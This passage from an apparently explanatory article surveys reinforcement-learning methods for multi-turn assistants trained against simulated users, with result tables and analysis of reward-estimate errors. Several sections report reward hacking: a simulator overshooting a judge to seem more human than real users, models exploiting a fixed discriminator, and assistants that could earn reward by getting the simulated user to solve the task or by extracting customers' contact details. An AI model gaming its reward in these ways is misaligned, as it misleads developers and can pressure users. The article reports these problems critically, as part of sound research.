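| DPO: own histories, last turn | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL: stored histories, last turn | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
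| REBEL: stored histories, rollouts from any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REBEL: own histories, last turn | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL: own histories, rollouts from any turn | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no further tuning | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

REFUEL's win rate averaged 56.6%, against 53.7% for the best DPO variant and 54.2% for the best REBEL variant. Several of the alternatives did better at the first turn. REFUEL led from the third turn on, and at the fourth and fifth it also passed the 70-billion-parameter model, which had been far ahead at the start. Each win rate has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so a gap at any one turn could be due to chance. The overall pattern is more convincing because it holds over three turns and appeared after both of REFUEL's training iterations.

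The REBEL rows suggest that REFUEL's gain comes from two changes. Replacing stored histories with the model's own raised the average from 51.5% to 54.2%. Keeping the stored histories but training on rollouts from any turn raised it by the same amount. REFUEL makes both changes, and its gain is close to the sum of their separate gains.

Llama-3.1-70B played the user in both training and testing, so the table can't show whether the advantage would hold with a different user. A second experiment took the user's messages from existing dialogues, some with questions written by people. On Anthropic's dialogues, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons with the untuned model, and the best REBEL variant won 80.2%. But the user's messages stay the same whatever the assistant writes, so the assistant gains nothing by asking questions.

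Gao and colleagues observe that REFUEL's replies are more concise and build on earlier turns, while the baselines tend to start their answers from scratch. In their example about tiles for a floor, the tuned model avoids redundant calculations but wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm in its first step.

### One score for the whole conversation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced for mathematical reasoning in 2024, doesn't need to return to a shared history at each turn. The assistant and the simulated user hold several complete conversations from the same opening, and a judge scores each one. A conversation's advantage is its score relative to the rest of the group:

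A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four conversations score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224, so the advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training raises the probability of every token the assistant wrote in the two better conversations and lowers it in the two worse ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. A clipping rule stops rewarding further change once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction, often 20%. The user's messages stay in the context but are excluded from the loss, as in *MIMESIS* (2026), because the assistant doesn't need to learn to write them.

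Suh and colleagues used GRPO in this form, with the average of two judges' ratings as the score. Each training step used 64 opening messages, with five conversations of up to five turns for each message. A run of about 300 steps therefore required around 100,000 simulated conversations. Although the assistant had at most 3 billion parameters, the run took roughly 600 GPU-hours because six of the eight GPUs were running the simulator and the judges.

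When Suh and colleagues varied the simulator's persona, they kept it the same for all five conversations in a group. Otherwise, a conversation with an impatient user would tend to score lower than one with a patient user, and the assistant would receive a negative advantage because of the persona rather than its own responses.

The main weakness of this method is that every reply in a conversation receives the same advantage. Suppose the assistant opens two of the four conversations with the same good question. In one it uses the answer to write a good draft, and the conversation scores 0.8. In the other it ignores the answer, and the conversation scores 0.2. The question receives an advantage of 1.34 in the first conversation and −1.34 in the second, although it was equally good in both.

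The method is still correct on average. If questions tend to lead to better conversations, they will tend to receive positive advantages, and with enough conversations the model will learn to ask them. But the effects of the other replies add noise, and longer conversations have more of it.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 the same four advantages as the scores above. As a result, when all the conversations in a group are about equally good, small judging errors have as much influence as real differences do in other groups.

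### Giving each turn its own credit

Some researchers use the simulated user to score individual turns. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark on managing other people's emotions, tracks how upset the user is and how willing they are to engage. It updates both after each reply, and training rewards the replies that improve them, however the conversation ends. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains a simulator to rate each of the assistant's turns from the user's point of view, and these ratings could also serve as rewards. Used alone, such rewards would ignore how a reply affects later turns, as single-reply labels do.

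*MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) trains models for emotional support using both the immediate and later effects of each reply. A judge represents the simulated user's unmet needs for three kinds of empathy as a point in three dimensions, and a reply's immediate reward is how much it reduces the distance from that point to zero need. If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 3, the three replies earn 3, −1 and 5. Adding up the rewards from each turn to the end gives 7, 4 and 5, so the second reply gets credit for the later recovery even though it set the user back. *MICA* puts the immediate rewards and these sums on comparable scales, then trains on a weighted mix of the two.

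On EMPA, a test of supportive conversation with simulated users, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after GRPO and 84.2 after *MICA*. The training rewards were based on EMPA's three-dimensional measure, so this is close to testing on the training objective. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the model scored 74.6 after GRPO and 75.7 after *MICA*, a much smaller difference.

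Zhang and colleagues point out that the conversations in a GRPO group diverge after the first reply, so the fourth reply in one conversation and the fourth in another respond to different histories. A fair turn-by-turn comparison would require a branching tree. With four candidate replies at each of five turns, the tree would have 1,024 complete conversations. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) uses a tree and forms a separate comparison group at each depth.

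Implicit turn-wise policy optimisation (ITPO), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, needs neither a tree nor a judge for each turn. The second model that it trains to predict final scores starts as a copy of the assistant. For every token the assistant wrote, the method computes

β · log[ probability under the second model / probability under a frozen reference ]

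Each token's reward is DPO's implied reward, computed for that token alone. These rewards sum to T over the whole conversation. The predicted score is σ(T), and training moves it towards the real score, which lies between 0 and 1. Because T is a sum over tokens, it can be split by turn, and each turn's reward is the sum over its tokens.

Wang and colleagues chose turns over tokens because the token values were unstable. During training, high values moved around among words such as "with" and "please", while the ranking of the turns settled quickly. The overall scale of the values still drifted, so a normalised version uses them only to divide up the real score:

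share of turn k = e^(T_k/η) / (sum of e^(T_j/η) over all turns j)

Here T_k is the total for turn k, and η, unlike in REFUEL, controls how evenly the turns share the credit. With totals of 1, 0 and −1 and η = 1, the shares are 67%, 24% and 9%, so a conversation that scored 0.8 gives its three turns rewards of about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. A very small η would give the whole score to the turn with the highest total, and a very large one would divide it equally. GRPO then compares each turn's reward with those of the same-numbered turns in the group. These turns still respond to different histories, so the objection in *MICA* applies here too.

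Wang and colleagues tested ITPO with a 3-billion-parameter assistant and a prompted Qwen2.5-14B as the user. These are the results with GRPO:

| How the turns receive credit | Maths tutoring: % correct | Writing: BLEU | Medical advice: diagnosis score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Full score for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random division of the score | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
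| Division by a language-model judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| Normalised ITPO | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

Coarse credit assignment produced most of the improvement in writing and medical advice but barely changed maths accuracy. Normalised ITPO did better on all three tasks, though its lead over the language-model judge was clear only in medical advice and small in the other two. Wang and colleagues report relative gains over ordinary GRPO of 25.3%, 1.6% and 11.3%, on a score that, judging by the results, deducts about five points per thousand tokens. On the writing task, the tuned assistant used nearly three times as many tokens, and the resulting deduction cancelled most of its gain in BLEU.

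A small comparison with human judgments supports the credit that normalised ITPO assigns to each turn. Three experts chose the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Normalised ITPO matched 48 of the 64 choices, where chance would give 16. Gemini 3 Pro matched 58 on the same conversations. A strong judge can apparently assign credit better than the trained predictor, but Wang and colleagues considered such judges too slow and expensive to use throughout training.

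### Preferences between whole conversations

All the methods above give each conversation a score. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, start from a judge who reads two complete conversations with the same opening and picks the better one. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to these choices would assume that the judge's preferences put all conversations in a single order, and they may not. In this invented example, the judge prefers whichever of two conversations is better on most of three criteria:

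| Conversation | Quality of the statement | Time taken | Manner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on quality and time, B beats C on quality and manner, and C beats A on time and manner. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, because A's reward would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts a 50% chance of either one winning any comparison. A majority vote among judges can also produce such a cycle, even if each judge ranks the three consistently.

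With no highest score to aim for, Shani and colleagues look for an assistant that no other assistant beats more than half the time:

π* = the π that maximises its lowest win rate against any rival π′

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In the example, an assistant that always produced conversations like A would lose to one that always produced C. An assistant that chose among A, B and C with equal probability would win half the time against any rival limited to these three.

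The Q-value then becomes the probability that the conversation following a reply beats a rival's conversation, minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The rival starts from the opening message and may never reach the same history, so a reply that improves a bad conversation may be compared with conversations that never went wrong.

Shani and colleagues train the assistant against a copy of itself, using an algorithm they call multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO). The assistant holds two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model estimates the probability that one is preferred to the other. They prove that an idealised version of MTPO converges to the equilibrium.

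The researchers tested MTPO on simulated lessons, in which a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that has its own preferred way of learning. Both were T5 language models trained on conversations written by Google's Gemini, and Gemini Ultra compared the resulting lessons. With 770-million-parameter models, the best version of MTPO won 72.3% of comparisons with a teacher trained on single-turn preferences and 71.2% with one trained on a Bradley–Terry reward for whole conversations. The teacher with the whole-conversation reward won only 54.8% of comparisons with the single-turn teacher at that size, but 82% with 3-billion-parameter models.

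Another baseline labelled pairs of replies by continuing the lesson after each one and comparing the endings, much as *CollabLLM* does. With a smaller model as judge, the teacher trained on these labels won 48.5% of comparisons against the teacher trained on ordinary single-turn labels, so looking ahead did not help. Shani and colleagues suggest that such estimates become biased as the teacher changes during training, which is a reason to keep generating fresh rollouts.

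Gemini Ultra also provided the preferences used for training, and the same model played the student in training and testing. The results show that MTPO does well with this judge and this student, but they don't show that people would learn more from the lessons.

MTPO also led in a second task without cyclic preferences, so cycles may not explain its lead. In that task, a simulated car dealer tried to sell at the highest price, and the preferences came from a Bradley–Terry model of the sale prices, so they contained no cycles. When both methods learned from preference data, MTPO reached an average price score of 58.6, against 53.2 for the Bradley–Terry reward. One remaining difference is that the reward model was fixed before training, while MTPO kept comparing the dealer's conversations with new ones from the current model.

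## How is a simulated user built and trained?

Researchers were training dialogue systems against simulated users long before large language models, mostly systems for booking restaurants, hotels and cinema tickets.

### From agendas to learned users

*Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) builds the simulated user from a goal and an agenda. The goal is what the user wants, such as three cinema tickets for a particular film tomorrow (an example from *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI*, 2018). The agenda is a stack of things the user still has to say, with the most pressing on top. At each turn the simulator takes one or more items off the top and sends them to the system, whose reply can put new items on top. If the top two items are "it should be a bar" and "it should serve beer", taking both produces a request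 for a bar that serves beer.

Schatzmann and colleagues set this simulator's parameters by hand and used it to train a dialogue system without any recorded dialogues. The system then did well with human subjects. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* identifies fitting the parameters to real dialogues as the next step. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) argues that the agenda model is a probabilistic framework in which hand-written rules are only one way to set the probabilities, although many papers call it rule-based.

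Later simulators relied more on data. In *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, Li, Lipton and Dhingra (2016) combined rules with collected dialogues for film bookings. In *Neural User Simulation for Corpus-based Policy Optimisation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Kreyssig, Casanueva and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to write the user's messages. Systems trained with this network did better than those trained with the agenda simulator, including in tests with real users.

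The usual reward was for achieving the user's goal. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (Tseng, Dai and colleagues, 2021) gave a booking system and a learned simulator the same reward for a successful dialogue, minus a small penalty for each turn. It used MultiWOZ, about 10,000 written dialogues between people, one of whom plays the booking system. Success in simulated dialogues rose from 58.0% to 71.6% when both models learned, and to 70.7% when only the system did. It reached 73.0% when both models were instead rewarded turn by turn, for example when the system asked for something new.

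*Is MultiWOZ a Solved Task?* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) gave both the dialogue system and the simulator a reward of 1 if the dialogue met the user's goal and 0 if it did not, and reached a success rate of nearly 98%. But sharing a reward favours a simulator that is easy to satisfy. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) criticises this setup because a compliant simulator hides the system's failures.

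### Asking an assistant to play the user

A role-playing simulator needs only a prompt, with no training. *CollabLLM*'s prompt contains a hidden goal and instructions to be vague and make mistakes. Zhu and colleagues, who work on a mental-health chatbot called Ash, use a much longer prompt of up to 15,000 tokens. It contains instructions on how to behave, the user's profile and stated concerns, summaries of earlier sessions, recent messages in full, and a summary of the real session that the simulator is about to re-enact. This last summary keeps the simulation on topic, but it means each simulated session has to start from a real one.

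The model that receives the prompt has usually been trained to be a helpful assistant. That training rewards complete, well-organised and agreeable text, while real users leave things out, lose patience and stop replying. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how far a prompt can override this training. They told the models to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typos, and chose the best of several prompts.

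In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in 61% of cases. An assistant trained with such a user could earn rewards by asking the user to solve the problem. In another test, the assistant fails to answer a question and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o dropped its original question 29% of the time.

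Prompted models also rarely end a conversation. Zhu and colleagues found that when GPT-4o played the user, it was almost never aggressive towards their chatbot and agreed with it more often than real users did.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *MIMESIS* reports results on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer requests with software tools. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% when each of three frontier models played the user. Two small off-the-shelf Qwen3.5 models instead lowered its success rate by about 15 points.

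### Training on the user's side of the log

Naous and colleagues presented an alternative, UserLM, at the ICLR conference in 2026. Ordinary chatbot training teaches a model to write the assistant's replies to a user's messages, whereas UserLM learns to write the user's messages. Its training data is 343,951 English conversations from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations mentioned earlier.

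For each conversation, GPT-4o first wrote a short statement of the user's intent, without details. For the personal-statement case, it might read "the user wants help writing a personal statement for an application". The model then learns to predict each user message from this intent and the conversation so far:

L = −log p( u_t | intent, u_1, a_1, …, u_{t−1}, a_{t−1} )

Here u_t is the user's message at turn t and a_t is the assistant's reply. The assistant's messages are in the context but not in the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. After the last reply, the target is a special marker that ends the conversation. A three-turn conversation therefore gives four training examples, one for each user message and one for the end marker.

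Developers need an intent to direct the simulator to a particular task, but if the intent includes every detail, the simulator mostly repeats it. If the intent is general, the simulator makes up the rest, so it may ask for a nursing statement in one rollout and a scholarship statement in the next. The assistant would then gain less reward from lucky guesses, but this variation would also rule out *CollabLLM*'s method of scoring the result against one reference document.

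The end marker is limited as a training signal for the assistant because it is the same whether users got what they wanted or gave up, and users typically leave without comment in either case.

Naous and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well UserLM predicts real messages. Perplexity is e raised to the average of −log p over all tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens each time. On PRISM, a set of conversations not used in training, the 8-billion-parameter UserLM had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 20.8 for the best prompted assistant. Training worked better when it started from a base model, which has had no assistant training, than when it started from an assistant model. Among the versions that started from assistant models, the 8-billion-parameter one had a higher perplexity (27.3) than the 1-billion-parameter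 one (18.5).

They also tested specific behaviours:

| Measure | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the intent (%) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending when the real user did (F1) | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote it (%) | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
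| Kept to the user's role (%) | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Kept to the original request (%) | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

F1 combines the share of real endings the simulator caught with the share of its own endings that were right, and 100 is perfect. UserLM beats both prompted models on every row. Naous and colleagues conclude that better assistants make worse simulators, which is a stronger claim than their results support. GPT-4o does better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures and worse on the other three, and the same is true of their larger and smaller Llama models. Making an assistant bigger does not reliably make it better or worse at simulating a user.

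In a final experiment, GPT-4o was the assistant in 650 conversations with each simulator, covering 65 maths and programming tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4% when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but they had no real users on these tasks for comparison, and some of the drop may come from UserLM's errors. UserLM revealed about 76% of the information specified in the tasks, against 85% for GPT-4o. In 43.8% of conversations, it also added requirements that were not in the task, such as a function name or a ban on certain commands. Real users also omit information and add requirements, but how often they do so on these tasks is unknown.

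### Learning from a detector of simulated sessions

Imitation is limited because the log holds only one message at each point, although the same user could have written many others. History mismatch also affects the simulated user.

Zhu and colleagues also found that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on more of Ash's sessions made the simulated user's messages more repetitive. With 40,000 sessions, 90.7% of the three-word sequences in its messages were distinct, compared with 96.5% for real users. With 160,000 sessions, the figure fell to 86.7% because the model settled on common phrases.

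Their method, DIAL, adds a second model, the discriminator, which reads a session and estimates after each user message the probability p_t that the session is real. A message's reward is the change it causes, measured in log-odds:

r_t = log[ p_t / (1 − p_t) ] − log[ p_{t−1} / (1 − p_{t−1}) ]

If a message lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.2, its reward is −1.39. DIAL takes the two worst messages in each session and has the simulator write eight alternatives for each. If the best alternative would have raised the probability to 0.6, its reward is +0.41. The original message and its best alternative form a preference pair for DPO. DIAL keeps a pair only when the rejected message has a negative reward and the preferred one has a positive reward.

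After each round of DPO, Zhu and colleagues train a new discriminator on the new simulator's sessions, because a simulator trained for long against one fixed discriminator would learn to exploit that discriminator's errors.

After three rounds, 94.8% of three-word sequences were distinct. Team members, who knew the simulators' quirks, tried to identify the real session in each of 100 pairs per simulator. They were right 67% of the time before DIAL and 55% after it, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

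Zhu and colleagues then checked whether the simulator could predict how often different chatbots go wrong. GPT-5 counted problems, such as unempathetic replies, in the real and simulated sessions of 14 chatbots. The correlation between real and simulated rates was 0.53 after imitation alone, 0.82 after two rounds of DIAL and 0.78 after three. These figures are imprecise because there were only 14 chatbots, with a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.94 for the correlation of 0.82 and about 0 to 0.83 for the correlation of 0.53. A plain Llama model with the same prompt reached 0.63, so imitation alone did not help here. GPT-5's counts were also rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 45% of the problems it flagged.

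The paper also repeats a real A/B test, in which some users of the service got the existing chatbot and others a version tuned to cause fewer problems. The percentages are the share of chatbot messages with a problem:

| Chatbot | Simulated users: existing → tuned | Real users: existing → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A (based on Qwen) | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% |
| B (based on Llama) | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% |
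| C (based on GPT) | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% |

The tuning failed, and the simulator correctly predicted this for chatbot A, the only one with a statistically significant change among real users. Zhu and colleagues describe all three results as consistent in direction, but chatbot C got worse with simulated users and slightly better with real ones. The simulated users in this test were trained by imitation alone, not with DIAL, so the test doesn't show whether DIAL's extra realism improves such predictions.

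The tuned chatbots learned from synthetic data that the team's simulator generated. This tuning made chatbot A worse with real people, and results from simulated users could also have given the team a reason not to release it.

### Rewarding messages that could pass for the user's own

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, replace the trained discriminator with a general language model as judge. The judge sees a particular user's earlier messages, the current conversation, and two candidate replies, one from the real user and one from the simulator. It gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply looks like the human one), and the reward is

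r = ( min(s, 5) − 1 ) / 6

A score of 4 means that the judge cannot tell, and earns 0.5. Any score of 5 or higher earns 0.67. Wang and colleagues added this cap because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write messages that the judge found more human than real people's messages. They call the method Turing-RL, after the Turing test, and train with GRPO on four candidate messages at a time.

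Turing-RL was compared with a reward for similarity to what the real user wrote. For example, if an assistant asked what a personal statement was for and the real user typed "nursing, sorry should have said", a similarity reward would favour simulated replies with the same content. Turing-RL can reward "scholarship" just as highly if that answer fits the user's history.

All the simulators started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after imitation training. Wang and colleagues recruited 360 people to pick the real user's message from each pair. The table gives the share of judgements in which they picked the simulator's message instead, with a margin of error of about five points:

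| Training | Chatbot conversations | Reddit discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49% | 41% |
| Imitation, then similarity reward | 50% | 52% |
| Imitation, then Turing-RL | 57% | 50% |

A perfect copy of the user would score 50%, and people already could not tell the other two simulators' chat messages from real ones. Turing-RL's 57% therefore suggests that it overshot in the way the cap was meant to prevent, although Wang and colleagues count it as a win. On Reddit, where imitation alone fell short, both rewards closed the gap.

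A separate language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did rate Turing-RL clearly above the others on chat, so it may have detected differences that people missed. Each of these judgements covers a single message, so none of them tests whether the simulated user would give up, change the request or finish the task at the same point as the real one.

### Matching the course of a whole conversation

TRACER, a simulator of customers who contact a business through a mobile app, targets those longer-term choices. The training set in *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,040 real customer-service sessions. A session counts as a conversion if the customer left contact details. Before each message, TRACER writes a short rationale and a score for how committed the customer is. For the real sessions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet assigned these scores after reading the whole dialogue, so they are estimates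 of what customers intended, not customers' own reports.

After imitation training, the simulator holds whole conversations with a fixed assistant. Part of its reward depends on whether its final score equals the real customer's. Another part compares the two sequences of scores with dynamic time warping, a method that lets one sequence run faster than the other:

R = η · exp( −α ( D + β |T* − T| ) / T )

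D is the total difference between the scores after this alignment, and T* and T are the lengths of the simulated and real conversations. α and β set how severe the penalties are, and η lowers the reward for scores that hardly change. Suppose the real customer's scores are 2, 3, 3, 4 and the simulated customer's are 2, 3, 4. A turn-by-turn comparison would find a mismatch at the third turn. Time warping matches the simulated 3 with both real 3s, so D is zero and the only penalty is for the difference in length. The alignment also shows which turns departed from the real customer's scores, and training reinforces those turns less.

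In the test set, 51.2% of real customers left their details. The rate was 50.5% with TRACER and about 12% after imitation training alone. Prompted models were far off in both directions, from 5.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 79.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, so role-playing simulators can fail in ways other than being too helpful. TRACER also predicted which customers would convert with an F1 of 79.6, compared with 68.2 for the best other model. Annotators asked to pick the real dialogue from a pair were right 49.5% of the time when the other dialogue came from TRACER, and more than 98% of the time when it came from a prompted general model.

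Matching the sequence of scores contributed only a little to this improvement. Removing that part of the reward lowered F1 from 79.4 to 78.3 in a repeated evaluation. Removing multi-turn reinforcement learning lowered it to 75.3, and removing all reinforcement learning lowered it to 33.2. Practising whole conversations therefore accounts for only about 4 of the 46 points that reinforcement learning added to imitation training.

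Chen and colleagues have used TRACER to compare seven assistants but not yet to train one. The assistant with the best-rated replies did not have the highest conversion rate. If an assistant were trained on TRACER with conversion as the reward, it would learn to get contact details out of customers.

*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas to simulate Chinese-language users in six areas, including medical and legal advice. A model writes a profile of each real user, simulates that user's conversation from the profile, compares it with the real conversation and revises the profile. The simulator then trains on users' messages and, through GRPO, on scores for how human it sounds, how well it fits the profile and how well it fits the context.

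### Simulated users that rate the assistant

A simulator that only writes messages needs a separate judge to provide the reward. The judge requires extra computation and may rate the conversation differently than the user would. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* has the simulator provide the reward instead. Before each message, the simulator writes a private assessment of the assistant's last reply. The assessment includes the user's thoughts, a rating from 1 to 5, whether the reply followed the instructions, and whether the user's reaction is criticism, praise or neither.

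Chat logs don't contain these assessments, so the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro infer them for 238,636 turns in WildChat. Gemini's input included the user's next message, which often reveals their reaction. It found criticism in 14% of turns and praise in just over 1%.

The simulator's ratings correlate somewhat with human ratings. In SimulatorArena, a set of conversations rated by people, the average rating from the trained 4-billion-parameter simulator correlated at 0.38 with the human rating, compared with 0.24 for a model of the same size that was only prompted. At 27 billion parameters the gap was much smaller, with 0.38 for the trained simulator and 0.34 for the prompted model.

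The researchers then used several simulators of the 4-billion size to train a small assistant, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with GRPO. They tested it on WildBench, where a judge checks each answer against a list of requirements:

| Simulated user | Source of the reward | Requirements met | Training compute (10¹⁹ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned assistant) | – | 28.8% | – |
| Prompted | Separate judge | 39.8% | 5.26 |
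| Prompted | Its own ratings | 40.5% | 2.10 |
| Trained on messages only | Separate judge | 40.6% | 5.29 |
| Trained on messages and ratings | Separate judge | 41.1% | 5.48 |
| Trained on messages and ratings | Its own ratings | 41.4% | 2.45 |

The saving in computation is the clearest result, because the simulator's own ratings worked at least as well as the judge's and took less than half the computation. The differences in quality are small. The setup that needs the least computation, a prompted simulator that also rates the assistant, gains 11.7 points, compared with 12.7 for the best setup. That difference is close to the variation between repeated test runs, which had standard deviations of up to one point. Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the ratings that the best simulator learned from and judged the final answers in the test.

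### Turning the user's thoughts into coaching

A rating shows that a reply disappointed the user, but not what would have been better. *MIMESIS*, from researchers at Meta, gets this information from the simulated user's private thoughts.

This simulator's thoughts have a firmer basis than Gemini's guesses because part of its training data is ThoughtTrace, a collection in which real users reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From these reports, the researchers also listed 13 awkward habits, such as judging an answer by criteria the user never mentioned, adding new requirements bit by bit, or refusing to answer clarifying questions. They then rewarded the simulator for showing a chosen habit naturally and at a suitable moment, and penalized it for announcing the habit instead of acting it out. An assistant that trains with this simulator therefore meets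 some users who won't answer clarifying questions, so asking them one wastes a turn.

RealUserSim is a benchmark that compares the behaviour of simulated users with that of real ones. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 on it, and the best general model, Claude Opus 5, scored 80.6.

During the assistant's training, a third model, the coach, reads the conversation, the assistant's reply, the simulated user's private thought and the user's next message. It writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. After the draft of a nursing statement, the note might be "check what the application is for before writing". The assistant doesn't write a new reply. Instead, a copy of it goes through the old reply with the note in view and recalculates the probability of every token. Each token then gets a weight:

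g = σ( β · [ log p(token, with the note) − log p(token, without it) ] )

With β = 1, a token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 when the note is present has a weight of 0.8. A token that falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has a weight of 0.2, and one that doesn't change has a weight of 0.5. Training raises the probability of every token in proportion to its weight, alongside the ordinary GRPO update. The coaching therefore never directly lowers a bad token's probability, and it cannot teach the assistant to ask a question if the sampled reply didn't contain one. When deployed, the assistant sees neither the notes nor the thoughts.

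The researchers trained agents in three ways and tested them in eight environments with nine simulated users that were not part of the training. The average score was 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5 as the user, 29.5 with MIMESIS, and 31.1 with MIMESIS and coaching. The three methods ranked in the same order with all nine users, though coaching added as little as 0.2 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash and as much as 2.6 with Claude Opus 5.

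This consistency makes it unlikely that the agents had merely adapted to one simulator's quirks. But five of the nine simulated users in the test were prompted general models, the kind that raised success rates far above the real figure on τ-bench. No people took part in the test, whereas Suh and colleagues had 283 participants try assistants trained with different simulators.

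## Where do errors in the reward estimates come from?

A reward estimate stands in for something that nobody can observe directly: the average quality of the conversations that real users would go on to have after a given reply. It can be wrong for four reasons. Developers may run too few rollouts, so that chance decides the average. They may stop the rollouts before the reply has had its full effect. The simulated user may respond differently from real users, and the scorer may misjudge the conversations that result. These errors add up:

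estimate − true value = sampling noise + cut-off error + simulator error + scorer error

Averaging over more rollouts reduces the sampling noise but not the other three errors, which are biases. A judge that scores the same conversation slightly differently each time also adds noise, so "scorer error" here means only the part of the judge's error that stays the same from one rollout to the next.

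### What more rollouts can fix

Suppose that the scores of conversations have a standard deviation of 0.3, whichever reply they follow, and that asking what a personal statement is for truly leads to conversations that are 0.1 better on average than drafting at once. With n rollouts per reply, the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √(2/n). If that difference roughly follows a bell curve, the chance of ranking the two replies correctly is

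P(correct) = Φ( 0.1 / (0.3 × √(2/n)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now suppose that the simulated user is too easily satisfied with drafts and overrates them by 0.15. The estimated gap is then −0.05 on average instead of 0.1.

| Rollouts per reply | Correct ranking, no bias | Correct ranking, draft overrated by 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 45% |
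| 3 | 66% | 42% |
| 10 | 77% | 35% |
| 30 | 90% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 12% |

With the bias, extra rollouts make the ranking worse. A single rollout does best only because its noise sometimes hides the bias.

Noise also does less harm in training than you would expect from the 66%, because a model learns from many comparisons. Over 1,000 similar histories with three rollouts per reply, about 660 of the preference labels would favour the question, and the model could learn to ask it. With the bias, about 580 would favour the draft, and collecting more data would only reinforce the model's preference for the draft.

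*AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that play users with assigned personas, shows the same contrast between single conversations and averages. It ran two GPT-6 models on the same tasks three times. On chat tasks, repeated runs agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If half of all runs passed, two runs of the same task would give different results 27% of the time. The overall scores varied little, with standard deviations of at most 2 points. The label for one pair of replies is based on only a handful of conversations, so it is likely to be noisier than these averages.

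*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) estimates a judge's noise by having it score the same response under variations that don't change its meaning. The paper studies responses that affect several people, and it attributes much of the inconsistency to shifts in how much weight the judge gives each person's interests. When a judge has to weigh helpfulness against length, the weight it gives each may shift in a similar way.

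According to the same analysis, this noise corrupts GRPO when it is large relative to the true differences between conversations in a group. If the true scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, the noise accounts for 90% of the variance in the observed scores.

Rollouts can agree closely and still give a wrong estimate. Suh and colleagues point out that role-playing simulators tend to write predictable messages, while real users rephrase confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. Ten rollouts with a predictable simulated user may all end with nearly the same score, and the average will look precise even if few real conversations would go that way.

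### Which biases change the ranking

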